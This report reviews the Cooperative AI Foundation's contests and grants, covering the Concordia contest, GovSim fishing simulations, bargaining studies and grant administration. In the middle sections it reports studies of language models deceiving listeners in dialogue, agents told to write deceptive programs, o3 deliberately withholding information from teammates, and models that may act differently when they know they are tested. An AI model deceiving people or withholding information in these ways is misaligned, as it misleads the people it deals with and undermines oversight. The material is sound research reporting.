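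Another merchant, Ivy Mossheart, was polite and persistent, made small counteroffers and left with nothing. The payoffs reward deals that benefit both sides, so an agent can lose points by being too stubborn or by giving too much away. A hand-written routine like the one at the river would help little here, because the other merchant can say anything.

### Modest scores and an upset in the final

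Smith and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. The overall average was 0.426, but averages for individual scenarios varied a lot, and one was close to 0.9. These scores cannot be compared with the Melting Pot scores, where 1 stood for the best baseline.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reported in March 2025 that 15 of the 25 final entries had beaten the best baseline. In the later statistical analysis, only five entries were clearly better than the rational agent, and most of the rest were about as good or significantly worse.

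Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the rational agent in persuasion, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The order of the leaders then changed in the final. The organisers ranked entries by Elo, a rating system from chess that depends on who does better than whom.

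| Entry | First stage | Final |
|---|---|---|
| In2AI Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The winner, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looked for common ground with the other characters while considering its own expected profit. Megamind, which had led the first stage, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The ratings of the five entries had been close at the start, so the result may not show that seeking agreement works better against strong partners. Three other ways of counting the final gave the same top three and also put Megamind fourth, ahead of the rational agent.

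Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents generalised well to different kinds of social situation, but their data support only a narrower claim about this contest. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless text, and entrants complained that their agents said one thing and did another. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was selfish, that it was bad at persuasion or that it had lost track of the game. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the average score of 0.426 does not show what current agents can do.

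### When ranking rewards harm

Putting the best entries against one another can reward agents for hurting their rivals, a problem Caspar Oesterheld described in July 2026 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. An agent that cares only about its own points has no reason to hurt another agent unless it gains by doing so. But if a prize depends on rank, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own.

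Suppose three entries play one another, and A can give up 1 of its own points to destroy 5 of B's.

| Entry | Points without the attack | Rank | Points after the attack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 22 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

The attack leaves A with fewer points and lowers the combined total by 6, but A now wins. A contest meant to find cooperative agents would have rewarded the most destructive move available. This spite comes from the contest's rules. A later grant funds work on spite that agents acquire in training.

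Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entries into two groups at random. Each entry plays only against entries in the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. A can't attack B if they are in the same group, and if they are in different groups, A loses a point by attacking and cannot improve its rank.

This design gives less information about each entry. With 40 entries, each would face 20 opponents, compared with 39 in an ordinary tournament. (Oesterheld's post gives the lower figure as 19, apparently a slip.) Outsiders might also combine the two lists to name an overall champion, and if that title carried prestige, entrants would again have a reason for spite. Organisers could make this harder by publishing only the rankings, but readers could not then tell a narrow win from a large one. Paying entrants in proportion to their points would avoid ranking, but it would also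 pay people merely for entering.

Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where an entry has few ways to hurt others without losing much itself, and greater in complex games and when only a few entries have a real chance of winning. With just two entries, for example, any harm to one helps the other.

The 2023 contest did not have this flaw, since its entries met only bots. The attacks on outsiders happened because the bots' losses did not count. The 2024 final came much closer to Oesterheld's worst case, with five contenders in open-ended worlds and a ranking by who beat whom. One entrant described an agent that manipulated its opponents' reasoning by repeating their stated plans in altered form, and called the environment "zero-sum", although the organisers had designed it to reward cooperation. There is no sign that spite decided the result.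 Splitting the six finalists into two groups as a remedy would have left each with only three opponents, so it is most limiting when there are few contenders, which is also when the temptation to spite is strongest.

### What the change of platform left behind

The first contest opened in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and still used agents that learned from coloured squares. By the time Trivedi and colleagues reported on it, they had already announced a successor with language-model agents, which many of the same people organised. The foundation had also begun funding research on language models in 2023. Contests helped the foundation move quickly because one lasts a few months, while a research grant can commit money for several years.

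The change made much of the 2023 work irrelevant to the new contest. The winning programs could play in only four worlds, and the baseline scores applied only to Melting Pot. Many of the other teams had relied on changing the rewards by hand, for instance by giving agents extra reward for cleaning the river, but Concordia's entrants could not retrain the model. Some of the methods may still be useful. One team trained its agents on the group's average reward, and developers could do the same with language models if they trained several together.

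The first contest's test design proved more lasting than its entries. Concordia kept the unfamiliar partners, the resident and visitor versions, the hidden final scenarios and the labels for the skills each scenario required. It also improved on the first contest by making hand-written routines much less useful. But the ranking still depended on each entry's own returns, so the organisers had not fully acted on their conclusion that they should also measure the effects on everyone else.

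The stated purpose changed too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* challenged entrants to advance multi-agent reinforcement learning. In its account of the 2024 contest, the foundation named building a community of researchers as the primary goal, ahead of finding good agent designs. That is a sensible aim when the technology may change again before anyone has analysed the results, as it did before Smith and colleagues' paper appeared a year after the contest.

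Participation figures alone do not show whether the community grew. The second contest had 197 participants and 878 submissions, but the number of teams reaching the final evaluation rose only from 23 the year before to 25. Participants' later work is more informative. Emanuel Tewolde went on to lead the *CoopEval* study, and Marta Garcia Segura went on to test shaping on language models. Both might have done that research anyway, and Tewolde came from a laboratory that the foundation already supported.

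Success in the contest also depended heavily on engineering. In a survey of 20 teams, those who rated themselves highly at programming and at working with open-source code finished higher, while knowledge of game theory did not seem to help. Fourteen teams said a lack of computing power had held them back, even though the contest provided $33,000 worth of support.

As of September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog lists no further contest of its own. Other organizers have continued to use the ranked format. In August 2026, IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* offered $6,000 in prizes for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. It included both people and AI agents as competitors and had a live leaderboard.

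## The language-model grants: shared resources, negotiation and measurement

The contests showed how quickly results about language-model agents can go out of date. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also funded slower research on these agents. Three grants totaling almost $1.1 million cover how the agents share resources, how they negotiate and how to measure whether they cooperate.

Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley received $450,000 for 2023 to 2025 to study cooperation, negotiation and deception in conversation. Max Kleiman-Weiner, also at Washington, received $293,574 for 2024 to 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, his project is a study of which cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents and how communication helps sustain them. Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan received $347,424 for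 the same years to make tests of cooperativeness faster, more rigorous and more standardised.

### A lake with 100 tons of fish

The best-known result connected with these grants is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and Kleiman-Weiner was one of the paper's three equal lead contributors.

Five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. The simulation then publishes the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A full run lasts 12 months.

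If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* in total, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), up to the lake's limit. The stock doesn't shrink as long as the agents catch no more than half of it. Starting from a full lake, they can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 10 tons a month and 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each agent gets 20 tons in total.

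A catch of 10 tons per agent is safe only while the lake is full. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons once and then goes back to 10. The first catch leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The next leaves 30, which double to 60, and the one after that leaves 10, which double to 20. In the fourth month the agents want 50 tons and there are only 20. They could have refilled the lake by taking 6 tons each in the second month, which would have left 50 tons to double to 100.

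Each agent also has a reason to take a little extra. If one takes 11 tons while the others take 10, the next month starts with 98 tons, and the group has to cut its catch from 50 tons to 48 to refill the lake. If all five share the cut equally, the greedy agent loses 0.4 tons and ends up 0.6 ahead, but the group ends up a ton worse off.

Piatti and colleagues built two more scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a common pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, so every model had 15 chances to last the year.

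| Model | Full-year runs out of 15 | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Most of the models never made the resource last the year, and the smaller ones usually ruined it in the first month. Even successful groups were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent and the average total fell from 66 to 34.8. In one of the better runs, the newcomer overfished at first and the others persuaded it to catch less.

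### Greed or bad arithmetic?

Many of these failures probably came from not seeing the consequences rather than from selfishness. In separate test questions, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch without group discussion, and none picked a sustainable one more than 30 per cent of the time. Accuracy on that test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Conversation helped because agents usually agreed on a low enough limit. Without conversation, overuse among the four best models rose by about 22 per cent.

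The researchers then tried universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added one sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total rose by 29 units.

This is a large effect, but the added sentence both prompted the agent to imagine everyone acting alike and gave it the sustainable limit, which the models had been bad at calculating. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the moral principle and how much from the number. A comparison group given only the limit would have helped.

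Researchers still use the platform. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, studies self-government in a GovSim commons. But the 2024 scores are now out of date, and newer models may fail for a different reason.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) provides some evidence from a simpler resource game played by 41 models with downloadable weights. Ten players share 100 tokens, and each may take up to 10. Whatever they leave triples and is split equally among all ten. A token is worth 1 to a player who takes it, while leaving it gives the group 3 but that player only 0.3. Everyone ends up with 10 if all take the maximum and with 30 if nobody takes anything. The models came close to the best joint outcome only 0.5 per cent of the time.

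The arithmetic here is easy, and agents gain by taking tokens. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found in *CoopEval* that newer models nearly always defected when they had no incentive to cooperate. The main question now seems to be whether models will keep to a sustainable limit, rather than whether they can work one out. Neither experiment establishes how current models would behave in GovSim itself, where the game lasts longer and agents can talk.

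The foundation's contribution to GovSim is hard to isolate. The first version of the paper appeared in April 2024, the year the grant began, and its acknowledgements list the foundation alongside German, Swiss and American public funders. The grant may have mainly extended an existing project.

### Agents that write the programs they play

The Carnegie Mellon laboratory's experiments on language models left out program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read one another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), colleagues at Washington, took up that idea in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, which has language models write short Python programs to play on their behalf. This gets around one of the main practical objections to the theory, because an agent can read its rival's program instead of its neural network.

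They first tested whether models could understand such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. To prevent models from relying on familiar names such as tit-for-tat, they removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

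That test doesn't measure how a program responds to defection, which a negotiator would care about most when deciding whether to trust or exploit it. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates both get the label "cooperative", because neither defects against a constant cooperator.

In the second experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, watched the programs play ten rounds, read the other's code and then wrote a new version. They did this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs with feints but did not substantially outscore their opponents in either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, which earlier researchers had used to study shaping.

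This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that visible code limits the gains from deceit. But it applies to one model playing against itself, and a stronger model might hide a trap that a weaker one could not find. Someone would also have to guarantee that the published program was the one making the decisions.

### Measuring a lie by what the listener believes

In an ordinary negotiation, agents can't show each other their code and have to rely on words. The grant to Jaques and Levine covered deception as well as bargaining, and both co-authored a study of deception, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In the study, one language model talked to another that had no reason to suspect it. In one of the four tasks, a seller who knows five facts about a house tries to persuade a buyer to visit.

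Counting false statements would miss a good deal of deception. Suppose the garden floods every winter, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it stays dry. The seller truthfully says that the garden gets lovely morning sun, and the buyer's estimate rises to 80 per cent. The seller's statement is true, but it has made the buyer's belief less accurate.

An earlier measure, deceptive regret, recorded how far the listener's beliefs moved. The remark about the sun would score 0.3. If the seller instead admitted the flooding and the buyer's estimate fell to 10 per cent, that honest answer would get a worse score, 0.4. The new measure, belief misalignment, measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts. The buyer starts 0.5 away from the truth and ends 0.8 away after the misleading remark, or 0.1 away after the admission.

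Abdulhai and colleagues found that this measure matched human judgements of deception more closely than the existing measures they tested. Across eight models, about 26 per cent of the speaker's turns were deceptive even when the instructions seemed harmless. Models trained on human feedback, the standard way of making commercial chatbots safe, were still deceptive in an average of 43 per cent of turns. The researchers then penalised deception using reinforcement learning over whole conversations, which reduced it by 77.6 per cent compared with other instruction-tuned models.

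A language model estimated the listener's beliefs throughout, so the measure's accuracy depends on how accurately that model estimates them. The models tested included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which were already old when the study came out. The measure can be used on any new model, though those percentages apply only to the models tested.

The belief misalignment measure can also be misused. A developer who trains an agent to lower belief misalignment could train a very good deceiver by reversing the sign of the reward. Opponent shaping posed the same difficulty for the foundation's test of differential progress. Candour can also conflict with an agent's loyalty to its principal, because a seller's agent that volunteers every fault serves the buyer and may lose the seller the sale. Belief misalignment measures the effect on the listener, but the developer still has to decide how much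 candour the agent owes to another agent's principal.

### Which negotiator would you send?

The Michigan project focuses on outcomes. A well-meaning agent that bargains badly can leave both sides worse off, so the project's designers want to credit agents for their skill at producing good results as well as their concern for others.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, had language models divide items that each side valued differently. Suppose A values a tent at 8 and a stove at 2, while B values them at 4 and 6. If A gets the tent and B the stove, the total value is 14 and neither would want to swap. If they get the opposite items, the total is only 6 and both would. The study uses both standards, welfare (how much value the agents create) and envy-freeness (whether anyone would prefer the other side's share).

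An agent's average score against a fixed list of opponents can mislead, because owners will consider what others are using when they choose their agents. The Michigan researchers therefore treat the choice of agent as a game, which they call a meta-game. They run many negotiations to estimate what the agents earn in each pairing, then look for an equilibrium. The following numbers are invented to show the method.

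| | Other owner sends a flexible agent | Other owner sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Send a flexible agent** | 7, 7 | 4, 9 |
| **Send a tough agent** | 9, 4 | 0, 0 |

A tough agent earns more than a flexible one when everybody else sends flexible agents, and less when everybody else sends tough ones. The two do equally well when two thirds of agents are flexible, because a flexible agent then earns ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 4 = 6 and a tough one earns ⅔ × 9 = 6. A population that starts out all flexible, earning 7 each, therefore settles at 6 each. A third type of agent that earned 5 against this mixture would have a regret of 1, meaning that its owner could have earned 1 more by sending either of the other types.

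Smithline and colleagues applied this method to nine language-model variants and some simpler programs. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid program called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. More detailed strategic advice in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

The ranking of particular models is dated, but the method corrects a fault in both contests, which ignored the harm an entry did to others. It also helps to measure how the parties divide a joint gain as well as its size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. More capable agents made the joint result more efficient but also extracted more from weaker counterparts. A test that reported only the combined gain would show this as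 progress, even if a customer with a cheaper, weaker agent kept losing.

### An objection from inside the foundation

In November 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which argues against some of the research the foundation had been funding. Cecilia Elena Tilli, its associate director for research and grants, wrote it and warns in the subtitle that "another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful".

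Tilli accepts that cooperation failures could be catastrophic even among aligned agents, but argues that good behaviour in a toy game is poor evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She gives four reasons. First, the games are too simple, and making them more complicated makes it harder to tell whether a result reflects cooperativeness or skill. Second, small changes in wording can alter what a model does, and the classic games probably appear in its training data. Third, current agents are not very good at pursuing goals, so one that cooperates because it hasn't noticed a chance to cheat may stop when it becomes more competent. Fourth, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

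GovSim has the third problem in reverse, because incompetence there can look like greed rather than goodwill. Its agents often overfished the lake because they misjudged how much they could sustainably catch, so their failure is not good evidence that they were greedy.

Tilli proposes that researchers study how particular properties of agents affect their interactions, and also measure how far a given agent has each property. One property on her list is patience. An example of the first kind of research is the calculation that cooperation between the two farms could last if each agent valued the next season at least half as much as the present one. To measure a model's patience, a researcher could offer it many choices between early and late rewards, in settings from invoices to machine maintenance, and estimate how much it values the future. Together, the two results would let researchers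 predict whether the model can sustain cooperation with a neighbour without running the groundwater game.

Her list came out of a workshop at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat and has five groups.

| Group | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Motives | Does the agent help others at a cost to itself? Does it want to end up ahead of them? |
| Understanding itself and others | Can it predict how others will respond? Can it tell whom to trust? |
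| Communication and commitment | Does it keep promises? Can it make credible threats? |
| Norms | Does it notice and follow social rules? Does it help to enforce them? |
| Strategy | Can it find deals that benefit everyone? How easily can others exploit it? |

Tilli does not claim that any of these properties is always desirable. An agent that is good at recognising dishonest partners might also be good at choosing victims. She also distinguishes capability from propensity, and expects today's propensities to be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes, so she wants researchers to track how the properties change as agents become more goal-directed.

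Her example of the first kind of work is the GovSim result on universalisation, which illustrates how hard it is to isolate a property, because the extra sentence changed what the agents knew as well as how they reasoned. Her example of the second kind is a set of decision theory questions by Caspar Oesterheld and others, which is easier to interpret because it tests one skill at a time.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closer to what she is asking for, because it is designed to separate unwillingness from incompetence. Ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information and need one another's pieces to finish tasks. Agents lose nothing by sharing, and all have instructions to maximise the group's revenue. In one version, a program sends all the necessary requests, so the agents mainly have to answer them. In another, a program answers all requests,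 so the agents only have to ask and submit their work. The figures are percentages of what perfect play achieves.

| Model | Normal version | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work when it received the information it needed, but it did not reliably pass information on to others. The researchers read the agents' private reasoning and found explicit decisions to withhold information. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that could do the work but did not share reliably, while step-by-step instructions helped models that struggled with the work itself. General capability did not predict which models would do well.

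The separation is not perfect. In the normal version, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests truthfully, but it did much worse when a program sent them. The program asks every holder of every missing piece in every round, so some agents may have struggled with the volume. Still, the experiment is far more informative than a single cooperation score. It also shows how narrow such scores can be, since o3-mini was among the best models in the Michigan bargaining study.

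Tilli concedes that a badly defined or overlooked property could undermine the results of her programme. She would keep simulations for checking whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. The later workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. This makes the proposal more realistic but more complicated, because researchers would have to put agents together even to measure those properties.

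Her argument matters for the foundation's long-horizon research because a dependable link between a property and an outcome could still hold for later models. All three grants produced results about language models within a few years, but the scores describe models that companies soon replaced.

### Games that predicted teamwork

Five months after Tilli's post, Kumar and colleagues reported that models' behaviour in simple games can predict results in a practical task. They had their 41 models play the resource game and five others, including one in which a group's result depends on its least hard-working member. The same models then did data analysis. In each of 17,388 runs, four teams of two or three agents took turns studying a dataset and writing a scientific report, and all the teams shared one computing budget. The researchers compared the reports with each model's behaviour in the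 games.

The games had predictive value even after the researchers allowed for model size and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Models that put in more effort in the least-hard-working-member game wrote more accurate reports. A round of all six games took about a minute and a half, compared with more than ten minutes for one science run.

This answers the strongest version of the objection, that toy games reveal nothing about behaviour elsewhere. A company choosing among open models for a team project might reasonably use such games as a first screen.

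But the associations are mixed. Models that put more effort into that game wrote less complete, lower-quality reports. Models that took more in the plain resource game wrote reports that were less accurate but scored much higher for quality. In the version where players could punish one another, models that took more wrote reports that scored lower for quality. This reversal may be a statistical artefact, because the language models probably behave similarly in both versions, and a statistical model can give large, opposite weights to two measures that are nearly the same. The thousands of runs also came from only 41 models, and the researchers' equation does not account for other differences between them, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow.

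The most consistent predictor was how much a model drew in a team-production game, in which ten players draw from a common pool to improve their own work and one poor contribution can ruin the result. Models that drew more wrote worse reports by all three measures. The result is hard to interpret because drawing less is not always better. If everyone draws the same whole number, the best choice is 6 out of 10, since drawing 5 makes the whole project fail and drawing more than 6 is wasteful. The analysis used average withdrawals as a linear predictor, so a model could look promising because it was careful with shared resources or because it had drawn too little to succeed.

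Kumar and colleagues call their result a predictive association and do not claim that cooperativeness caused the better reports. In one of their experiments, asking models to think about the other players' minds made them more cooperative in the games. The same kind of prompt made the science reports more complete but did not improve their accuracy or quality. Behaviour in games can therefore help to rank models without showing how to improve them. Research in Tilli's programme would have to show how to improve them if it is to guide design and regulation.

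The science teams also shared one goal. An agent could waste the budget, but it didn't work for anyone who would benefit from another team's failure, so the results are weak evidence about the mixed-motive settings that most concern the foundation. The study also used models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it does not test Tilli's worry that agents will behave differently once they pursue goals more competently or recognise that they are being tested. In a closer test, the teams would have different owners, one team could gain from another's loss, and the researchers would publish the predictions from the games before the work began.

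## The 2024 and 2025 grant rounds: unspent money, new criteria and fellowships

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation invited anyone with a research proposal on cooperative AI to apply for a grant. It set four deadlines between January and October, received just over 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total. That was less than half of its grant budget, which must therefore have been more than £1.3 million. In December it was still waiting for revisions to two more proposals, worth about £170,000 together.

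The payments in that year's accounts match three projects on the foundation's list: the Michigan project on measuring cooperation, Max Kleiman-Weiner's project at Washington on norms, and a Harvard project on using AI to help negotiators in humanitarian crises.

Grants to institutions fell from £1.80 million in 2023 to £750,000 in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. The donor kept paying because it had committed $11.4 million over four years. The foundation ended 2024 with reserves of £2.72 million, about 18 times its own minimum, and held them in cash that earned no interest. At 4 per cent, the reserves would earn about £109,000 a year, enough for another small grant. Delaying grants could do more harm than losing this interest if advanced AI arrives early.

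### Why so few proposals succeeded

In its review of the year, the Cooperative AI Foundation blamed itself for much of this. A large majority of applications fell outside its field, and many of the rest did not fit its priorities. The foundation had deliberately kept the scope broad, and it concluded that it had failed to explain what it wanted. It accepted none of the three winning proposals as first submitted. One applicant had already revised the proposal, and the other two had to meet conditions based on reviewers' comments.

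Rejections also caused problems. Staff wrote detailed feedback for many unsuccessful applicants, who often took any feedback as encouragement. Some resubmitted proposals that the foundation was very unlikely to fund in any form. Several others with promising work did not reapply, even though the foundation had encouraged them.

The process was also slow and expensive. Staff and hired reviewers chose which proposals to send to outside experts, and a committee of senior researchers recommended the winners. Most of these researchers were volunteers with more pressing work, and the committee's membership changed between rounds, so it was hard to learn from earlier decisions. From the third round, the committee also checked the early rejections. Each of the committee's two stages added about a week. Reviewers forwarded any proposal they were unsure about, so senior people spent a lot of time on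 applications with little chance of funding.

The foundation's diagnosis is believable but probably incomplete. A clearer call can discourage unsuitable applicants, but few researchers worked on cooperative AI in 2024, and a clearer call can't produce more of them.

### What changed in 2025

For 2025 the foundation replaced its broad invitation with a list of research areas that applicants had to choose from. It planned two rounds a year, each with two stages. Applicants first sent a proposal of up to two pages. The foundation then invited a small number to write a full proposal, gave them reviewers' comments and let them reply and revise before it decided.

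The foundation also opened an early-career track, which offers up to £100,000 for a project of up to 12 months carried out mainly by one person. Reviewers for this track also consider whether the grant would advance a promising researcher's career. Staff took over making the final recommendations because they follow every round and are accountable for the results. Advisers can still add their own.

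The foundation also decided to tolerate more mistaken rejections. It expected to cut the effort spent on the early stages by about 40 per cent while losing very few good proposals. Suppose, for example, that reviewers have 400 hours. If they read every application closely, they spend 300 hours and find six promising ones. Each of these needs 50 hours of advice before it is good enough to fund, so the remaining 100 hours are enough for two. If they read more quickly, they spend 180 hours and miss one of the six, but the remaining 220 hours are enough for four.

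This argument relies on the foundation's view that reviewers can easily recognise an exceptional proposal. This view is hard to check, because the foundation rarely learns what a rejected project would have achieved. An unusual idea may also look weak when described in two pages.

The results are only partly public. By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) had published three grants for projects starting that year and had made four more. That was more projects than in 2024, but the three published grants totalled only about £150,000. The planned second round may never have taken place. Apart from a joint fund with other organisations, the latest research call that the foundation listed in November 2026 had a deadline of 18 January 2025.

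Cecilia Elena Tilli, who announced the changes, has since left the staff and is now an affiliate. The foundation had wanted its own employees to decide on grants so that the same people would learn from each round, but with a team this small, one departure can take away much of that experience.

The terms may still put off some established researchers. Projects can last at most two years, and a university can add no more than 10 per cent for overheads. Two years is also short for a funder that looks ten to twenty years ahead.

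### Judging research for systems that do not exist

In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that it cannot know for sure whether a project will matter to AI systems that nobody has built yet. It marks down projects as less likely to be relevant if they depend heavily on features of current systems that the foundation expects to change, or if their theoretical assumptions are so restrictive that the results are unlikely to apply to real advanced AI.

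Two grants made before the foundation published these criteria show how they work. Kleiman-Weiner's project includes GovSim, the simulated lake that five agents can overfish. The first GovSim scores depended heavily on the 2024 models' poor ability to work out a safe catch, which was likely to change. But the project's main question is how norms emerge among self-interested agents that can talk. That question does not depend on one generation of models, and researchers can run the same simulation with newer ones.

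GovSim's assumptions are a bigger worry, because its agents all run on the same model and see one another's catches. A finding that conversation protects the lake from overfishing might not hold for agents that come from different companies and can hide their catches.

The other example is a Harvard project by Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, which received $140,000. It studies situations in which a leader commits to a strategy before the others choose theirs, in order to get them to cooperate. Game theorists call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the groundwater example, the water authority could act as leader by announcing a fine of 2.1 for pumping, just above the minimum that works.

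The choice of fine doesn't depend on a particular AI model, so new models will not make the method obsolete. But the authority has to know what each farm can gain, and the farms' agents have to respond to the fine in their owners' interests. If a lone pumper actually earns 5.5 instead of 5, pumping still brings 3.4 after the fine, compared with 3 for holding back, so one of the farms will do better to pump. The Harvard researchers planned to use multi-agent reinforcement learning, which can reduce this problem because a leader can learn from how others respond. But the leader might have to learn again whenever the other agents changed.

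The assumption that agents respond sensibly to incentives may fit future AI systems better than current ones. The language models in *CoopEval*, for example, often responded badly to a partner's good record.

The foundation's two criteria are in tension. An experiment on real models can become outdated quickly, while a theory that leaves out the details of any model usually has to make more assumptions. Even a project that meets both criteria may address a problem that future agents never have.

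### Why measurement came first

The foundation's top priorities for 2025 were defining and measuring the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation. It sees this as groundwork for building AI systems with desirable properties. Better measures would also help the foundation apply its test of differential progress.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation favours measures that distinguish good uses of a capability from bad ones. An agent that makes promises and one that makes threats would score the same on a test that measured only credible commitment.

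The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists spite, vengefulness, seeking influence over other agents and valuing a particular idea of fairness as examples of propensities. Some can help or harm depending on the situation. For example, a readiness to punish can deter cheating but also prolong a feud.

The foundation also wants researchers to check whether others can exploit a cooperative agent, because few owners would use one that is easily exploited. For example, an agent that always holds back at the pump and one that plays tit-for-tat each earn 30 over ten seasons if their neighbour always holds back, so a test with only that neighbour wouldn't show the difference between them. If the neighbour always pumps, the first agent earns nothing and the tit-for-tat agent earns 9.

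The foundation's list of topics also includes whether a propensity survives further training. Tewolde cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado, who found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. One model's cooperativeness may therefore be a poor guide to its successor's. The foundation expects to fund research on the origins of capabilities and propensities only if the research aims at general conclusions about causes. For instance, a finding that a certain kind of training makes models spiteful could still apply to models developed after the experiment. Two of the 2025 grants, on spite and coercion, fit these priorities closely.

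### Seventeen grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation had published 12 grants by the end of 2024 and added five in July 2025. The table lists the kind of system each project's description mentions.

| Start | Recipient | Amount | What the project studies | Language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Carnegie Mellon (Conitzer) | $500,000 | Decision theory and game theory for AI agents | No |
| 2021 | Oxford (Foerster, Schroeder de Witt) | £166,370 | Several agents that learn together | No |
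| 2023 | MIT (Hadfield-Menell) | $134,175 | Reinforcement-learning contest | No |
| 2023 | University College London (Khan) | £10,000 | Opponent shaping | No |
| 2023 | Cornell (Halpern) | $123,682 | Theory of individual and shared intentions | No |
| 2023 | Bonn (Barfuss) | €172,000 | Reinforcement learning in large groups | No |
| 2023 | Washington and Berkeley (Jaques, Levine) | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception in conversation | Yes |
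| 2024 | Harvard (Gerstgrasser, Parkes) | $140,000 | Reinforcement learning with a leader | No |
| 2024 | Harvard (Procaccia) | $233,264 | Combining many people's preferences | No |
| 2024 | Stanford (Gerstenberg, Sadigh) | $500,000 | How people judge simulated agents that help or hinder | No |
| 2024 | Michigan (Chakraborty, Wellman) | $347,424 | Measures for learning agents and language models | Yes |
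| 2024 | Washington (Kleiman-Weiner) | $293,574 | Norms for shared resources | Yes |
| 2024 | New York University (Vinitsky) | $150,974 | Agents that adapt quickly to new partners | Not stated |
| 2024 | Harvard (Doshi-Velez) | $213,707 | AI help for human negotiators | Yes |
| 2025 | Center on Long-Term Risk (Taylor) | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite | Probably |
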